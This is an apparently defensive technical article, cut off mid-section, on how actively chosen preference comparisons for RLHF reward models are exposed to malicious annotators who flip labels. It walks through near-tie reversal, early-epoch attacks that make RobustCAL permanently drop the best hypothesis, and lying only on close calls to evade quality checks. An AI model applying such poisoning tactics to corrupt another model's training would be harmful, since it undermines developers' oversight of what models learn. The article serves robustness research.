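# Label Savings Against Exposure to Malicious Labels in Active Preference Learning

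## Choosing which comparisons to label, and who might lie

In active preference learning, a learning algorithm chooses which questions to ask human annotators. Each question asks an annotator to choose the better of two outputs, usually two answers that a language model gave to the same prompt. The annotator's choice is called a preference label. Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, which gives any output a score, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

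Choosing comparisons well can cut the number of labels a developer has to buy. It also tends to give each label more influence on the result, which is a problem if some annotators lie. The developer therefore needs to know when the savings are worth that risk and when it is safer to pick comparisons at random.

### How labels become scores

Most of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

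P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the scores. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 0.9.

Suppose ten annotators compare two chatbot answers about how to get coffee out of a wool jumper, and six choose the short answer, A, over the thorough one, B. The scores are fitted to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With only this pair, the fitted model predicts a 0.6 chance that an annotator chooses A, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If nine had chosen A, the gap would be about 2.2. Adding the same number to both scores changes no prediction, so only the gap matters.

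In practice, training proceeds in small steps, each proportional to the difference between the label and the model's prediction. If the model gives A a 0.9 chance of being preferred, a label for A raises the gap in proportion to 0.1, while a label for B lowers it in proportion to 0.9. If A is the honest label, a false label for B therefore changes the gap nine times as much.

A real reward model computes scores from features of the text instead of storing a separate score for every answer, so a label about coffee stains also shifts the scores of other answers with similar features. As a result, a few thousand labels can cover answers no person has judged, but a false label can also do harm beyond its own pair.

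### What a label costs

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that one human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples, so the figure covers only annotators' labour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, gives a lower price of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Time probably limited that project more than money did, because fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week and the effort lasted about nine months.

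At $1.30 each, 10,000 labels cost $13,000, and at the Skywork pace they take three to five weeks. Halving the number saves $6,500 and a couple of weeks. That is not much money for a large company, but the savings matter more when each label needs an expert. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives medical assistance as an example.

Language models can also supply the labels, at one or two cents an example by Banerjee and colleagues' accounting. In their tests, training on this synthetic data matched or beat training on human data at every budget where they tried both, and on helpfulness the human data became competitive only at the $13,000 budget. So a developer who still pays people presumably wants something that a language model does not provide, which makes those people's honesty matter more.

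### Three labels for ten pairs

Suppose a developer has ten unlabelled pairs and money for three labels. A reward model trained on earlier labels predicts which item in each pair would be preferred.

| Pair | Topic | Predicted chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooking | 0.51 |
| 2 | Cooking | 0.53 |
| 3 | Cooking | 0.48 |
| 4 | Cooking | 0.70 |
| 5 | Cooking | 0.85 |
| 6 | Cooking | 0.95 |
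| 7 | Medicine | 0.56 |
| 8 | Medicine | 0.80 |
| 9 | Medicine | 0.92 |
| 10 | Tax | 0.88 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the reward model scores each topic by a single, separate feature, so a cooking label gives no information about tax. The model then makes its lopsided predictions on the pairs whose answers differ most in that feature.

Random sampling draws three pairs, each with the same chance of being picked regardless of the predictions. The tax pair gets a label in three draws out of ten, and one draw in six contains only cooking pairs.

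Stratified sampling is random sampling in which the developer sets a quota for each topic or group in advance. With a quota of one label per topic, it always draws pair 10, along with one of the six cooking pairs and one of the three medical pairs.

Uncertainty sampling takes the pairs whose predictions lie nearest to 0.5. Those are pairs 1, 3 and 2, all of them about cooking.

Optimal design, a method from the statistics of planned experiments, uses the items' features to spread the labels so that no prediction is badly estimated. Here it picks pairs 6, 9 and 10, one from each topic, because a topic's weight can't be estimated without a label from that topic. Within each topic it picks the pair whose answers differ most, because a wider difference gives a more precise estimate of the weight. Two common versions choose the same pairs in this example. D-optimal design minimizes the joint uncertainty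 about all the weights, and G-optimal design minimizes the worst uncertainty about any one prediction.

Uncertainty sampling and optimal design are both forms of active selection, which means choosing pairs by a rule meant to make each label more informative. In this example they have no pairs in common, so a claim that active selection in general is exposed to liars, or safe from them, may not hold for both.

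The Bradley-Terry formula explains why closely matched pairs are worth labeling. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) shows that the information in a label is the product of how much the two answers differ in their features and p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins. The second factor is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 at p = 0.9. The paper compares a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a novice, whose result reveals little about either player.

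Zhao and Jun go further and argue that the classical designs are flawed because they depend on the width of the confidence interval around each score gap and ignore where the interval lies. The winner is already known if the interval lies entirely above zero, even if it is wide, but remains uncertain if a narrow interval includes zero. Their rule picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. In their example with d unrelated pairs, one pair has a tiny score gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. The number of labels needed grows like d/ε² under a G-optimal rule and like d + 1/ε² under theirs. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, before constants and logarithms. The comparison assumes that every annotator is honest.

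Some active rules do the opposite and select pairs with wide margins. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested one that first picks the prompts on which the language model's own answers vary most and then, from those prompts, the pairs with the largest predicted score gap. This rule gained little over random sampling.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes, drawing on older statistical literature, that the best comparisons can depend strongly on the scores the developer is trying to learn. An active learner therefore estimates the scores from early labels and uses the estimate to choose later comparisons, so someone who corrupts the early labels may also change which comparisons come next. This cannot happen with random sampling, because the labels don't affect which comparisons are chosen.

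### Malicious annotators

A malicious annotator is a person or account that answers in order to mislead the learner, unlike a careless annotator or one with unusual tastes. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways an attacker could gain control of labels: joining a crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, getting hired through an outsourcing firm, opening fake accounts, putting malware on other users' devices, or bribing annotators. In the paper's model, the attacker can flip only a limited number of labels, because accounts and bribes cost money, and cannot rewrite the answers being compared. Checking the labels afterwards has limited value because preferences are subjective, so there is no answer key and a lie can look like an unusual opinion.

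The risk depends on three quantities. The malicious share, β, is the fraction of labels that come from malicious annotators. The label budget, n, is the number of labels the developer buys. The targeting factor, τ, is the malicious share on the items the attacker cares about divided by the malicious share on the whole set.

Suppose 200 (2%) of 10,000 labels are malicious, and the attacker cares only about questions on one company's products, which account for 500 of the labels. If questions reach annotators at random, about 10 of those 500 labels are malicious and τ is 1. If malicious annotators can skip tasks until 50 of their labels fall on these questions, the malicious share there is 10% and τ is 5. If all 200 malicious labels fall on these questions, the share is 40% and τ is 20, the maximum in this example.

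Exposure to malicious labels depends heavily on whether the attacker controls a constant share of the annotators or a fixed number of labels. With a constant share, a developer who recruits twice as many people gets twice as many liars. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) models this case using Bradley-Terry comparisons from a faithful and an adversarial population in fixed proportions. With a fixed number, the total of false labels stays the same however many labels the developer collects. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) calls this total the corruption count, C. If the attacker instead controls a constant share β of n labels, C equals βn.

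A larger budget dilutes a fixed number of false labels, but not a constant share of them. For example, 200 false labels are 20% of 1,000 labels but 0.2% of 100,000. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) proved in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* that if a constant fraction of voters always back the weaker item, a standard ranking algorithm can have an error that never shrinks to zero. They also showed that no algorithm is reliable once half the voters are malicious.

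This matters for active selection because its purpose is to buy fewer labels. The saving factor, g, is how many times more labels random sampling needs to reach the same accuracy when everyone is honest. If g is 4, the developer buys 2,500 labels where random sampling would take 10,000. An attacker with 200 false labels then holds 8% of the data rather than 2%, regardless of which pairs those labels fall on. If the attacker instead controls a constant 2% of the labels, that share is the same under both methods.

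### What the attacker knows when lying

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) define two types of attacker for ordinary samples in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*. An oblivious attacker decides which samples to corrupt, and how, before the data exist. An adaptive attacker inspects the data before deciding. For preference labels, the natural question is whether the attacker knows which pair the learner has picked. In Di and colleagues' model, the attacker sees the pair and the honest answer to it before choosing whether to flip the label. In the earlier model that they set out to replace, the attacker has to act before the learner picks.

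Human annotators are somewhere in between, because they always see the question before they answer it but normally don't see other people's labels. An account running a fixed script, such as "always choose the longer answer", has in effect committed to its answers in advance.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that a learner can cancel the adversary's extra knowledge by collecting more data and running on a random subsample. Their bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so 1,000 labels become about a trillion, far too many for anyone paying by the label. Canonne and colleagues found that the extra knowledge gives the adversary an advantage in at least one statistical task, detecting whether the mean of a distribution has shifted, but not in estimating the mean. Both papers assume independently drawn data.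 Choosing questions based on earlier answers breaks that assumption, so neither result carries over directly to active selection.

### The near-tie calculation

Suppose honest annotators prefer A to B with probability p, where p is above one half, and a share β of annotators says B every time. The expected fraction of votes for A is (1 − β)p. The majority turns when this falls below one half, which happens once

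β > 1 − 1/(2p)

The table gives the threshold for four pairs. It also shows how a malicious share of 10% changes the fitted score gap, assuming enough labels that sampling error is negligible.

| Honest preference for A (p) | True score gap | Share that turns the majority | Fitted gap at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 9% | −0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 33% | 0.73 |
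| 0.90 | 2.20 | 44% | 1.45 |

A small malicious minority can reverse the majority preference on a near-tie pair, where honest annotators split almost evenly. In the earlier example of the company's products, a malicious share of 2% overall and a targeting factor of 5 would reverse a 55–45 preference but not a 60–40 one. If developers buy only one label per pair, no pair has a majority to reverse. The threshold then applies roughly to groups of pairs with similar features, because the reward model pools their labels.

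A rule that picks close pairs may be more exposed to malicious labels than random sampling, because it spends more of the budget where few liars are needed to change the result. An attacker who reads the questions can also answer the easy ones honestly to pass quality checks and lie only on close calls, where a false answer looks reasonable.

The outcome may not be so bad. Reversing a near-tie often does little harm, because honest people barely preferred A to begin with. The harm does depend on who gains. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) observes that fake reviews work in much this way, placing an item above its close alternatives with little effort, and that position may be worth a lot to a seller. In the last column of the table, the 10% share also moves the 0.90 pair's score gap by 0.75 and the 0.55 pair's by only 0.22, so lopsided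 pairs are affected more if the size of the scores matters and not just their order. Optimal design favoured such pairs in the ten-pair example.

Uncertainty sampling picks pairs for which the model's prediction is near 0.5, but people may not be split on those pairs. A reward model with little training may predict 0.5 for a pair that nine in ten people would label the same way, and malicious annotators would have to make up 44% of all annotators to flip that label. As the model improves, the pairs it is unsure about should increasingly be the ones that split people, which suggests that exposure to malicious labels grows later in the labelling.

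Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether active selection is more exposed in practice. The quantity to measure is the amplification factor, a, which is how many times further the same malicious share moves the fitted model under active selection than under random sampling. The near-tie calculation gives a reason to expect a above 1 for some rules, but it doesn't show how large a is. Uy (2026) found in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* that even without an attacker, the robustness of uncertainty sampling to noisy labels varied with the dataset, the budget and the kind of noise.

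## Proofs about active learning with corrupted labels

Binary search is about the simplest active learner. Suppose a developer wants to know how long a chatbot answer can be before annotators call it too long. Answers run up to 1,024 words, and the true cutoff is 300. Annotators judge a 512-word answer, then a 256-word one, and each judgment halves the remaining range, so ten judgments find the cutoff to within a word. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that in problems like this, active learning needs about log(1/ε) labels to reach an error rate of ε, while random sampling needs about 1/ε.

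Suppose the first annotator lies and says that 512 words is fine. The learner rules out every cutoff below 512. The next nine annotators honestly answer "too long", and the search ends at 512, because the learner never asks about shorter lengths again. With random sampling, a few hundred honest labels would outweigh the lie.

Honest annotators also disagree, so algorithms meant for real data don't treat one answer as final. These algorithms can still fail in much the same way. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) proves when this happens and proposes an algorithm that recovers.

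### The setting

The learner sees unlabeled examples one at a time and decides immediately whether to request each one's binary label. The goal is to choose, from a fixed list of candidate classifiers called hypotheses, one whose error rate is within ε of the lowest on the list. Preference labels fit this setting if each example is a pair of answers and its label records whether the first was preferred.

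The theorems depend on four quantities. The first is n, which in this section means the number of examples that arrive, not the number of labels the learner requests.

R* is the error rate of the best hypothesis on honest labels. It's rarely zero, because on a pair that splits annotators 60–40, even the best prediction is wrong 40% of the time. If the predicted chances in the earlier table of ten pairs were the true ones, and some hypothesis always picked the majority's choice, R* would be the average size of the minority, 0.28.

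At each step, the attacker has a plan for falsifying the label of every example that might arrive. The corruption count C is the sum, over all n steps, of the largest shift in any label's probability under that step's plan. If 5% of annotators are malicious and examples reach annotators at random, no label's probability moves by more than 0.05, so C is at most 0.05n. C includes steps where the learner doesn't buy the label, so it is larger than the number of false labels in the developer's dataset.

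Targeting greatly increases C because only the largest shift counts. In the earlier example, where every malicious label fell on one company's products, 40% of the labels on those products were malicious, so C is 0.4n rather than 0.02n. In general, C can be as large as τβn, where β is the overall share of malicious labels and τ is the targeting factor.

The last quantity is the disagreement coefficient, θ. For each fraction r above a set floor, consider the hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of examples. θ is the largest value, over all such r, of the share of examples on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree, divided by r. For the word-count cutoff θ is 2, because cutoffs close to the true one disagree only in a narrow band around it. θ is 1,000 if the best hypothesis treats 1,000 equally common topics alike and each rival makes an exception for one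 topic, because each rival differs from the best on only 0.1% of examples but together they disagree on all of them. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) describes an active problem as easy when good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of the examples. The learner can then ignore the rest. Chen and colleagues mostly treat θ as a constant.

### What random sampling guarantees

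As a benchmark, Chen and colleagues analyse a learner that buys every label and picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors. Its error rate exceeds R* by at most about

ε + R\*C/n

once n reaches about R\*/ε² + 1/ε. This and the other formulas below drop constants and most logarithms, including one that grows with the number of hypotheses.

Because of the factor R\*, malicious labels add fairly little error in the benchmark when R\* is small. A false label affects the choice between two hypotheses only if they disagree on that example, and the share of examples on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. If R\* is 0.02, good hypotheses disagree on only a few per cent of examples, so most false labels raise their measured errors equally. A malicious share of 5% then adds about 0.001 to the error, compared with 0.0125 when R\* is 0.25.

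The guarantee for random sampling also fails when too many labels are corrupted. One term of the full bound contains the factor 1/(1 − 4C/n)², which is 1.6 when 5% of the labels are corrupted, 25 when 20% are, and infinite when 25% are.

### RobustCAL deletes hypotheses

RobustCAL is the standard algorithm for this setting. Several groups developed it in the 2000s, when the worry was honest noise and not attackers. It works as follows:

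1. Start with every hypothesis on the list.
2. When an example arrives, check whether the remaining hypotheses agree on its label. If they do, skip it. If any two disagree, buy the label.
3. At checkpoints spaced further and further apart (after 1, 2, 4, 8 examples and so on, if the logarithm in the schedule has base 2), count each hypothesis's errors and delete any that trails the current leader by more than a threshold.
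4. At the end, output the remaining hypothesis with the fewest errors.

Skipping a label in step 2 loses no useful information, because the remaining hypotheses all agree on that label, so it can't help choose between them. The threshold in step 3 allows for random sampling error, so it shrinks as labels accumulate, but it doesn't allow for deliberately false labels.

Chen and colleagues construct an example in which that omission leads to failure. The following version uses preferences, with numbers that fit their conditions. Honest annotators split evenly on 64% of pairs and all prefer the first answer on the other 36%. Hypothesis A always predicts the first answer. Hypothesis B predicts the second answer on the evenly split pairs and on another 1% of all pairs, where annotators all prefer the first. A's true error rate is 0.32 and B's is 0.33.

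The attacker now lowers the first answer's share on the even pairs from 50% to 47%. A's error rate rises to 0.34 and B's falls to 0.31, so B appears to lead by 0.03. Ignoring constants, the threshold drops below 0.03 after about 700 examples, and RobustCAL deletes A. With only B on the list, no disagreement remains, so the learner never requests another label and the attacker can stop. Under random sampling, honest labels would keep arriving and A would eventually regain the lead.

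This attack corrupts only about 3% of labels. As in the earlier near-tie calculation, it works by tipping near-ties, and the harm is small. The learner ends up with a hypothesis that is worse by 0.01, but no number of further examples will correct this.

### A looser threshold, and why timing still matters

Chen and colleagues' first remedy is to raise the threshold by half the estimated share of examples on which the two hypotheses disagree. A and B disagree on 65% of pairs, so A may now trail by more than 0.32 before the learner deletes it, and an apparent gap of 0.03 is harmless.

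Let ρ be the share of examples on which two hypotheses disagree. After t examples, false labels can shift the difference between their error rates by at most 2ρC/t. If C is at most t/8, this shift is at most ρ/4. A margin of half the learner's estimate of ρ is then enough for the learner to keep the best hypothesis at every checkpoint, with some room for error in the estimate.

The looser threshold also keeps some bad hypotheses on the list for longer, so the algorithm needs more labels. The number of extra labels stays proportional to R\*, again because two hypotheses can disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates. The modified algorithm requests about R\*n + log n labels, the same order as with honest annotators, and its error bound matches random sampling's ε + R\*C/n.

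With the constants restored, the guarantee is much weaker for preference data. The bound on the chance of buying any given label is roughly 14R\* times the disagreement coefficient. Even with a coefficient of 1, the bound exceeds 100% whenever R\* is above about 0.07, so the theorem guarantees no saving at the ten-pair table's value of 0.28. Constants in proofs like this are usually pessimistic, and the algorithm may well save labels in practice.

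Corruption also has to stay below one eighth at every checkpoint, not just on average over the whole stream. An attacker who falsifies the first 1,024 of 100,000 labels and then stops corrupts about 1% of the stream but every label at the 1,024-example checkpoint. The best hypothesis may then trail a poor one by the full share of examples on which they disagree, which is twice what the loosened threshold tolerates, and RobustCAL permanently deletes it. The learner then requests labels only where the surviving hypotheses disagree, so if they all make the same mistake on some kind of example, it never requests the labels that could correct it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can never reach an accuracy finer than the gap between the best hypothesis and the runner-up.

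The same attack would add only about 0.01R\* to the error of random sampling. So an attacker who gets many accounts onto a labelling project in its first days could do lasting damage under RobustCAL but almost none under random sampling.

### CALruption lowers probabilities instead

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, CALruption, never deletes anything. They adapted this idea from BARBAR, an algorithm for repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. BARBAR keeps trying options that look bad, but less often.

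CALruption divides the stream into epochs, each four times as long as the one before, regardless of the labels. In the first epoch the learner requests every label. After each epoch it estimates how far each hypothesis falls short of the best and sorts the hypotheses into layers, with a cutoff that halves from one layer to the next. It then gives every possible example a probability of being labelled in the next epoch, which is high if two hypotheses that both look good disagree on the example and low if only bad ones do.

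Suppose two hypotheses disagree on 64% of examples, and no better pair disagrees on the same ones. By the algorithm's formula, the probability of requesting a label on one of these examples in the fifth epoch is 16% if both hypotheses are in the top layer and 0.06% if one of them is in the bottom layer. The probability falls by a factor of four with each layer down. Epochs grow by the same factor, so a hypothesis that stays in the bottom layer is still tested on about the same number of labels in every epoch, which is enough for it to move back up.

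To keep its estimates unbiased, the learner weights each label by the inverse of the probability of requesting it. A label requested with probability 0.06% counts as about 1,600 labels. At that weight, one corrupted label could do a lot of damage, and even uncorrupted labels would make a simple average vary widely. CALruption therefore uses Catoni's estimator, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

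The longer epochs also reduce the effect of early false labels. Suppose every label in the first epoch is false and all later ones are uncorrupted. By the fifth epoch, which is 256 times as long, the first epoch distorts the estimated gaps by less than 1%.

For about 1/ε² examples, the guarantees are:

| Corruption | Error above R* | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|
| No epoch more than 1/32 corrupted | ε + R\*C/n | R\*²n + log n + R\*C |
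| Any pattern | ε + C/n | R\*²n + log n + C |

The second row holds even for the attack that ruins RobustCAL, but it lacks the factor R\* that protected random sampling. This loss is often smaller than it looks because the full theorem penalizes each epoch separately. If an attacker ruins one short early epoch and attacks only mildly afterwards, the harsher penalty applies only to that epoch.

CALruption also needs more examples. At ε = 0.02 it needs 2,500, where random sampling and RobustCAL need 675 if R* is 0.25 and only 100 if R* is 0.02. The theorem's constants raise the 2,500 to more than a billion. An extra example is just two more generated answers that nobody has to label, so 2,500 seems manageable, but no developer would run the algorithm on a billion. Its value is therefore in showing that recovery from early corruption is possible.

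### Honest disagreement caps the saving

Even without an attacker, active learning can save only so much. With honest labels, random sampling needs about R\*/ε² + 1/ε labels, and the best active learners need about R\*²/ε² + log(1/ε). At ε = 0.02:

| R* | Random sampling | Active learning | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 675 | 160 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 29 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 5 | 20 |

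The label counts omit constants, so only their ratios are meaningful, and a count of five does not mean that five labels are enough to train a classifier. As ε shrinks, the saving factor settles near 1/R\*, which is about 50 for R\* = 0.02, although it is only 20 at ε = 0.02.

The saving is capped because an active learner can skip examples whose answer is already clear, but it can't avoid the noise in the rest. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that a label count of R\*n is unavoidable in the worst case. Since random sampling uses all n labels, the saving can't exceed a factor of about 1/R\*. Until recently, general proofs guaranteed a saving of this size only when the disagreement coefficient was small. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* removed that condition by proving that, for every hypothesis class, the leading term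 of the active label count is random sampling's multiplied by a factor proportional to R\*.

Preference labels have a high R\* whenever the answers are close in quality. In the ten-pair table, R\* is 0.28, so active learning can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most 3.6. A developer who pays $1.30 a label and would need 10,000 labels under random sampling could save at most about $9,400, before counting the cost of any attack. Where annotators nearly always agree, the cap is far higher, but random sampling also needs fewer labels.

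The cap applies to average error, which a mistake on a near-tie barely increases. The saving can be larger under a stricter goal. In Zhao and Jun's 100-pair example, the learner must name the right winner in every pair, including the single near-tie. It gets its fiftyfold saving by concentrating its labels on the near-tie, where it also takes the fewest liars to change the result.

### Adding a malicious share

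Suppose a constant share β of annotators is malicious and examples are assigned to annotators at random, so C = βn. The next table uses R\* = 0.25 and ε = 0.02. Each cell gives the number of labels and the bound on error above R\*.

| Malicious share | Random sampling | RobustCAL, looser threshold | CALruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 675; 0.020 | 175; 0.020 | 160; 0.020 |
| 1% | 675; 0.023 | 175; 0.023 | 166; 0.023 |
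| 5% | 675; 0.033 | 175; 0.033 | 285; 0.070 |
| 20% | more than 675; 0.070 | no guarantee | 660; 0.220 |

At 1% the choice hardly matters, since all three methods have the same error bound and the active ones keep their fourfold saving.

At a 5% malicious share, RobustCAL with the looser threshold keeps its label saving and has the same error bound as random sampling. These theorems therefore give no reason to expect an amplification factor above 1, apart from constants, when the malicious share is small and spread evenly over time. CALruption does worse because 5% is above its 1/32 limit, so the harsher bound applies. If R\* is 0.02, its label count is about 130, compared with 100 for random sampling, and its error bound is 0.07, compared with 0.021.

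When 20% of labels are corrupted, the looser threshold has no guarantee, and CALruption uses almost as many labels as random sampling but has an error bound three times as large. Random sampling needs more than 675 labels because its bound includes a factor of 25, but it is still the safest of the three.

These figures compare upper bounds, so they show what each method guarantees. A method with a worse bound isn't necessarily worse in practice.

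As before, an attacker with a fixed number of false labels does more damage when the learner requests fewer labels. Twenty-five false labels would add about 0.009 to random sampling's error but 0.036 to RobustCAL's. They would also make up 14% of RobustCAL's 175 labels, which is above the one-eighth limit.

Targeting also lowers the malicious share that RobustCAL's looser threshold can tolerate, since C can reach τβn. A targeting factor of 5 cuts that share from 12.5% to 2.5%, and a factor of 20 cuts it to 0.6%. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) studies an attacker who targets a particular item. Its learner chooses labels from a fixed pool that the attacker has partly corrupted, and the number of labels it uses grows with ((s + ε)/ε)², where s is the corrupted share and ε is the error the developer will accept. At ε = 0.02, this multiplies the count by 2.3 for a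 1% share, by 12 for 5% and by 121 for 20%. Active selection is therefore a good way to get reliable answers about individual items only when the corrupted share is small compared with the acceptable error.

### How far the theorems reach

Chen and colleagues study binary classification, where a hypothesis only has to predict which answer wins. A reward model also has to learn how much better the winning answer is, and false labels can distort that margin without changing which answer wins. Other proofs cover learning from comparisons directly, mostly in terms of regret, the total amount by which a learner's choices fall short of the best ones.

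The attacker in their model is also restricted. An early draft considered only attackers who fix all their plans before the stream starts. In the published version, Chen and colleagues state that CALruption also works against an attacker who reacts to everything that has happened so far, as long as the attacker sets each step's plan before that step's example appears. The plan can be a rule such as "lie whenever this company comes up". The theorem counts such a plan as corruption at every step, even when the company doesn't come up, so it covers annotators who lie selectively, but its guarantee against them is weak.

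As written, neither algorithm can run on a large reward model. Both keep track of every hypothesis, and CALruption also compares every pair, which means 500 billion comparisons for a million hypotheses. There are ways to avoid this when labels are honest. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, for example, uses ordinary supervised training instead of a list of surviving hypotheses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same idea could simplify CALruption, but leave this to future work.

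Developers are more likely to use uncertainty sampling, which keeps a single model and updates it with each label. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Raj and Bach, 2021) analyses a randomized version for linear classifiers. This version always requests the label of an example on the model's decision boundary, and requests other labels with a probability that falls with distance from the boundary but never reaches zero. The paper proves that the misclassification rate is at most a term that shrinks like 1/n, where n is again the number of examples seen, plus a term proportional to the noise in the data. The method never permanently rules out the best hypothesis, because a model that early labels have pushed off course can move back. But the proof covers noise in the data, not an attacker who chooses when to lie. It also doesn't cover the stricter rule from the ten-pair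 example, which labels only the closest pairs.

Chen and colleagues left open whether an active learner that can withstand any pattern of corruption must accept the error term C/n instead of random sampling's R\*C/n, and whether it must see more examples. Neither question seems to have a published answer. Related work has moved to other kinds of attack. For example, *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses label queries to find fake accounts and links in a network. If the C/n term turns out to be unnecessary, a developer could have protection against early corrupted labels with no extra loss of accuracy. For now, random sampling is the only one of the three methods whose error bound keeps the factor R\* no matter when the corrupted labels arrive.

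## Proofs about preference comparisons with flipped labels

Proofs that deal directly with preference comparisons usually require the learner to choose both answers in each comparison and also to avoid showing people bad ones.

Suppose a chatbot now and then shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user's choice is useful to the developer, but two bad answers are no use to the user. The contextual duelling bandit is the standard mathematical model of this situation. It runs for T rounds, and each round goes as follows:

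1. A prompt arrives (the "context").
2. The learner picks two answers to it.
3. One person chooses the better answer.
4. The learner pays for poor picks. The charge is the difference in score between the best available answer and the first pick, plus the same difference for the second pick.

If the best answer scores 1.0 and the learner shows answers scoring 0.8 and 0.5, the round adds 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 to the regret, which is summed over all T rounds. The learner sees only the labels, not the regret. Each round yields one label, so T is also the label budget n.

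A learner that picks at random incurs about the same regret in every round, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The best learners improve over time, and their total regret grows only in proportion to √T.

### How RCDB limits the effect of a false label

Di and colleagues assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the learner has to find the weights. The attacker sees the chosen pair and the honest label, and can flip C labels in total. Di and colleagues call their algorithm RCDB, short for robust contextual dueling bandits.

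RCDB calculates an uncertainty, u, for every possible pair. u is high when few earlier comparisons involved similar differences in features. Uncertainty sampling uses a different measure, which depends on how close a prediction is to 0.5. If a thousand people have split evenly on a pair, the prediction is 0.5 but u is very low.

In each round, RCDB adds up the estimated scores of the two answers and a bonus proportional to u, and picks the pair with the highest total. When it refits the model, it gives each label the weight

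w = min(1, α/u)

where α is a threshold that the developer sets in advance. A label with a weight of 0.2 counts as a fifth of a label.

Suppose there are three topics, each with its own feature, and the developer wants protection against 10 false labels. The recommended α is about √d/C, or 0.17, if we ignore a factor for the shape of the preference curve. The first label on a topic has an uncertainty u of 1, so it counts as 0.17 of a label. After nearly 50 labels on that topic, u has fallen to 0.2 and the next label counts as 0.87. Soon after, new labels count in full.

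So the weight reduces the influence of the labels that active selection is designed to collect. A label on a poorly understood pair is informative because few other labels bear on the same question, and a false label there does a lot of damage for the same reason.

Choosing pairs well still helps despite the discount. By the algorithm's formula, the information in a label grows roughly with u² if the label is unweighted and with αu if it is discounted. Doubling a pair's uncertainty therefore doubles the information in a discounted label, whereas it would quadruple the information without the discount.

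The weights also help against the early attack that made RobustCAL fail. Nearly every pair is uncertain at the start, so the first labels get little weight, and RCDB never permanently rules out an answer.

### Where the bound comes from

Di and colleagues prove that RCDB's regret is at most about

d√T + dC

before constants, logarithms and a factor for the preference curve. The proof has three main steps.

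First, the weight limits how far a false label can move the fitted model. Measured against the learner's uncertainty, one flip moves it by at most w × u, which is never more than α. All C flips together move it by at most αC = √d. Honest disagreement already causes an error of about that size, so the learner only has to widen its confidence intervals by a constant factor.

Second, the regret in any round is at most about √d times the uncertainty of the chosen pair. In rounds where the label counts in full, these uncertainties add up to at most about √(dT), which gives the d√T term.

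Third, in rounds where the label is discounted, they add up to at most about d/α, or √d × C, which gives the dC term.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, had already used this kind of weight in a simpler problem where the learner picks one option and receives a numeric reward. They point out that some earlier algorithms had regret of about d√T + dC√T. With three features (d), 10,000 rounds (T) and 10 corrupted rewards (C), that regret is about 3,300, compared with about 330 when using the weights.

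Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Suppose one of d possible answers is better than the rest, which are all tied. The attacker replaces the label with a coin toss the first C times the best answer comes up. After dC/4 rounds, at least half the answers have appeared fewer than C times. If the best answer is one of those, the labels contain no evidence that it is better, and the learner's regret has grown with each poor pick.

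If a constant share β of labels is malicious, C is βT and the unavoidable part of the regret is dβT, which grows in proportion to T. With d = 10 features and a malicious share of 2%, the average regret per round never falls below about 0.2, ignoring constants. Once β reaches about 1/d, the guarantee is no better than for a learner that never improves. A model with 1,000 features reaches that point at a share of 0.1%, although real attacks may do far less damage than the worst case.

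The factor for the preference curve is 1/κ, where κ is the curve's smallest slope. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope is p(1 − p), so if no pair is more lopsided than 90–10, κ is 0.09 and both terms of the bound become 11 times larger. Di and colleagues' second algorithm, RCDB-S, estimates the slope for each pair separately. This removes 1/κ from the √T term but not from the corruption term, because an attacker who sees each pair can flip only the labels of lopsided pairs. In the near-tie calculation, too, flipped labels moved the score gap furthest on lopsided pairs.

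### Why good algorithms are easy to fool

The developer has to know C to set α, but C is hard to know because attackers don't reveal how many labels they have falsified.

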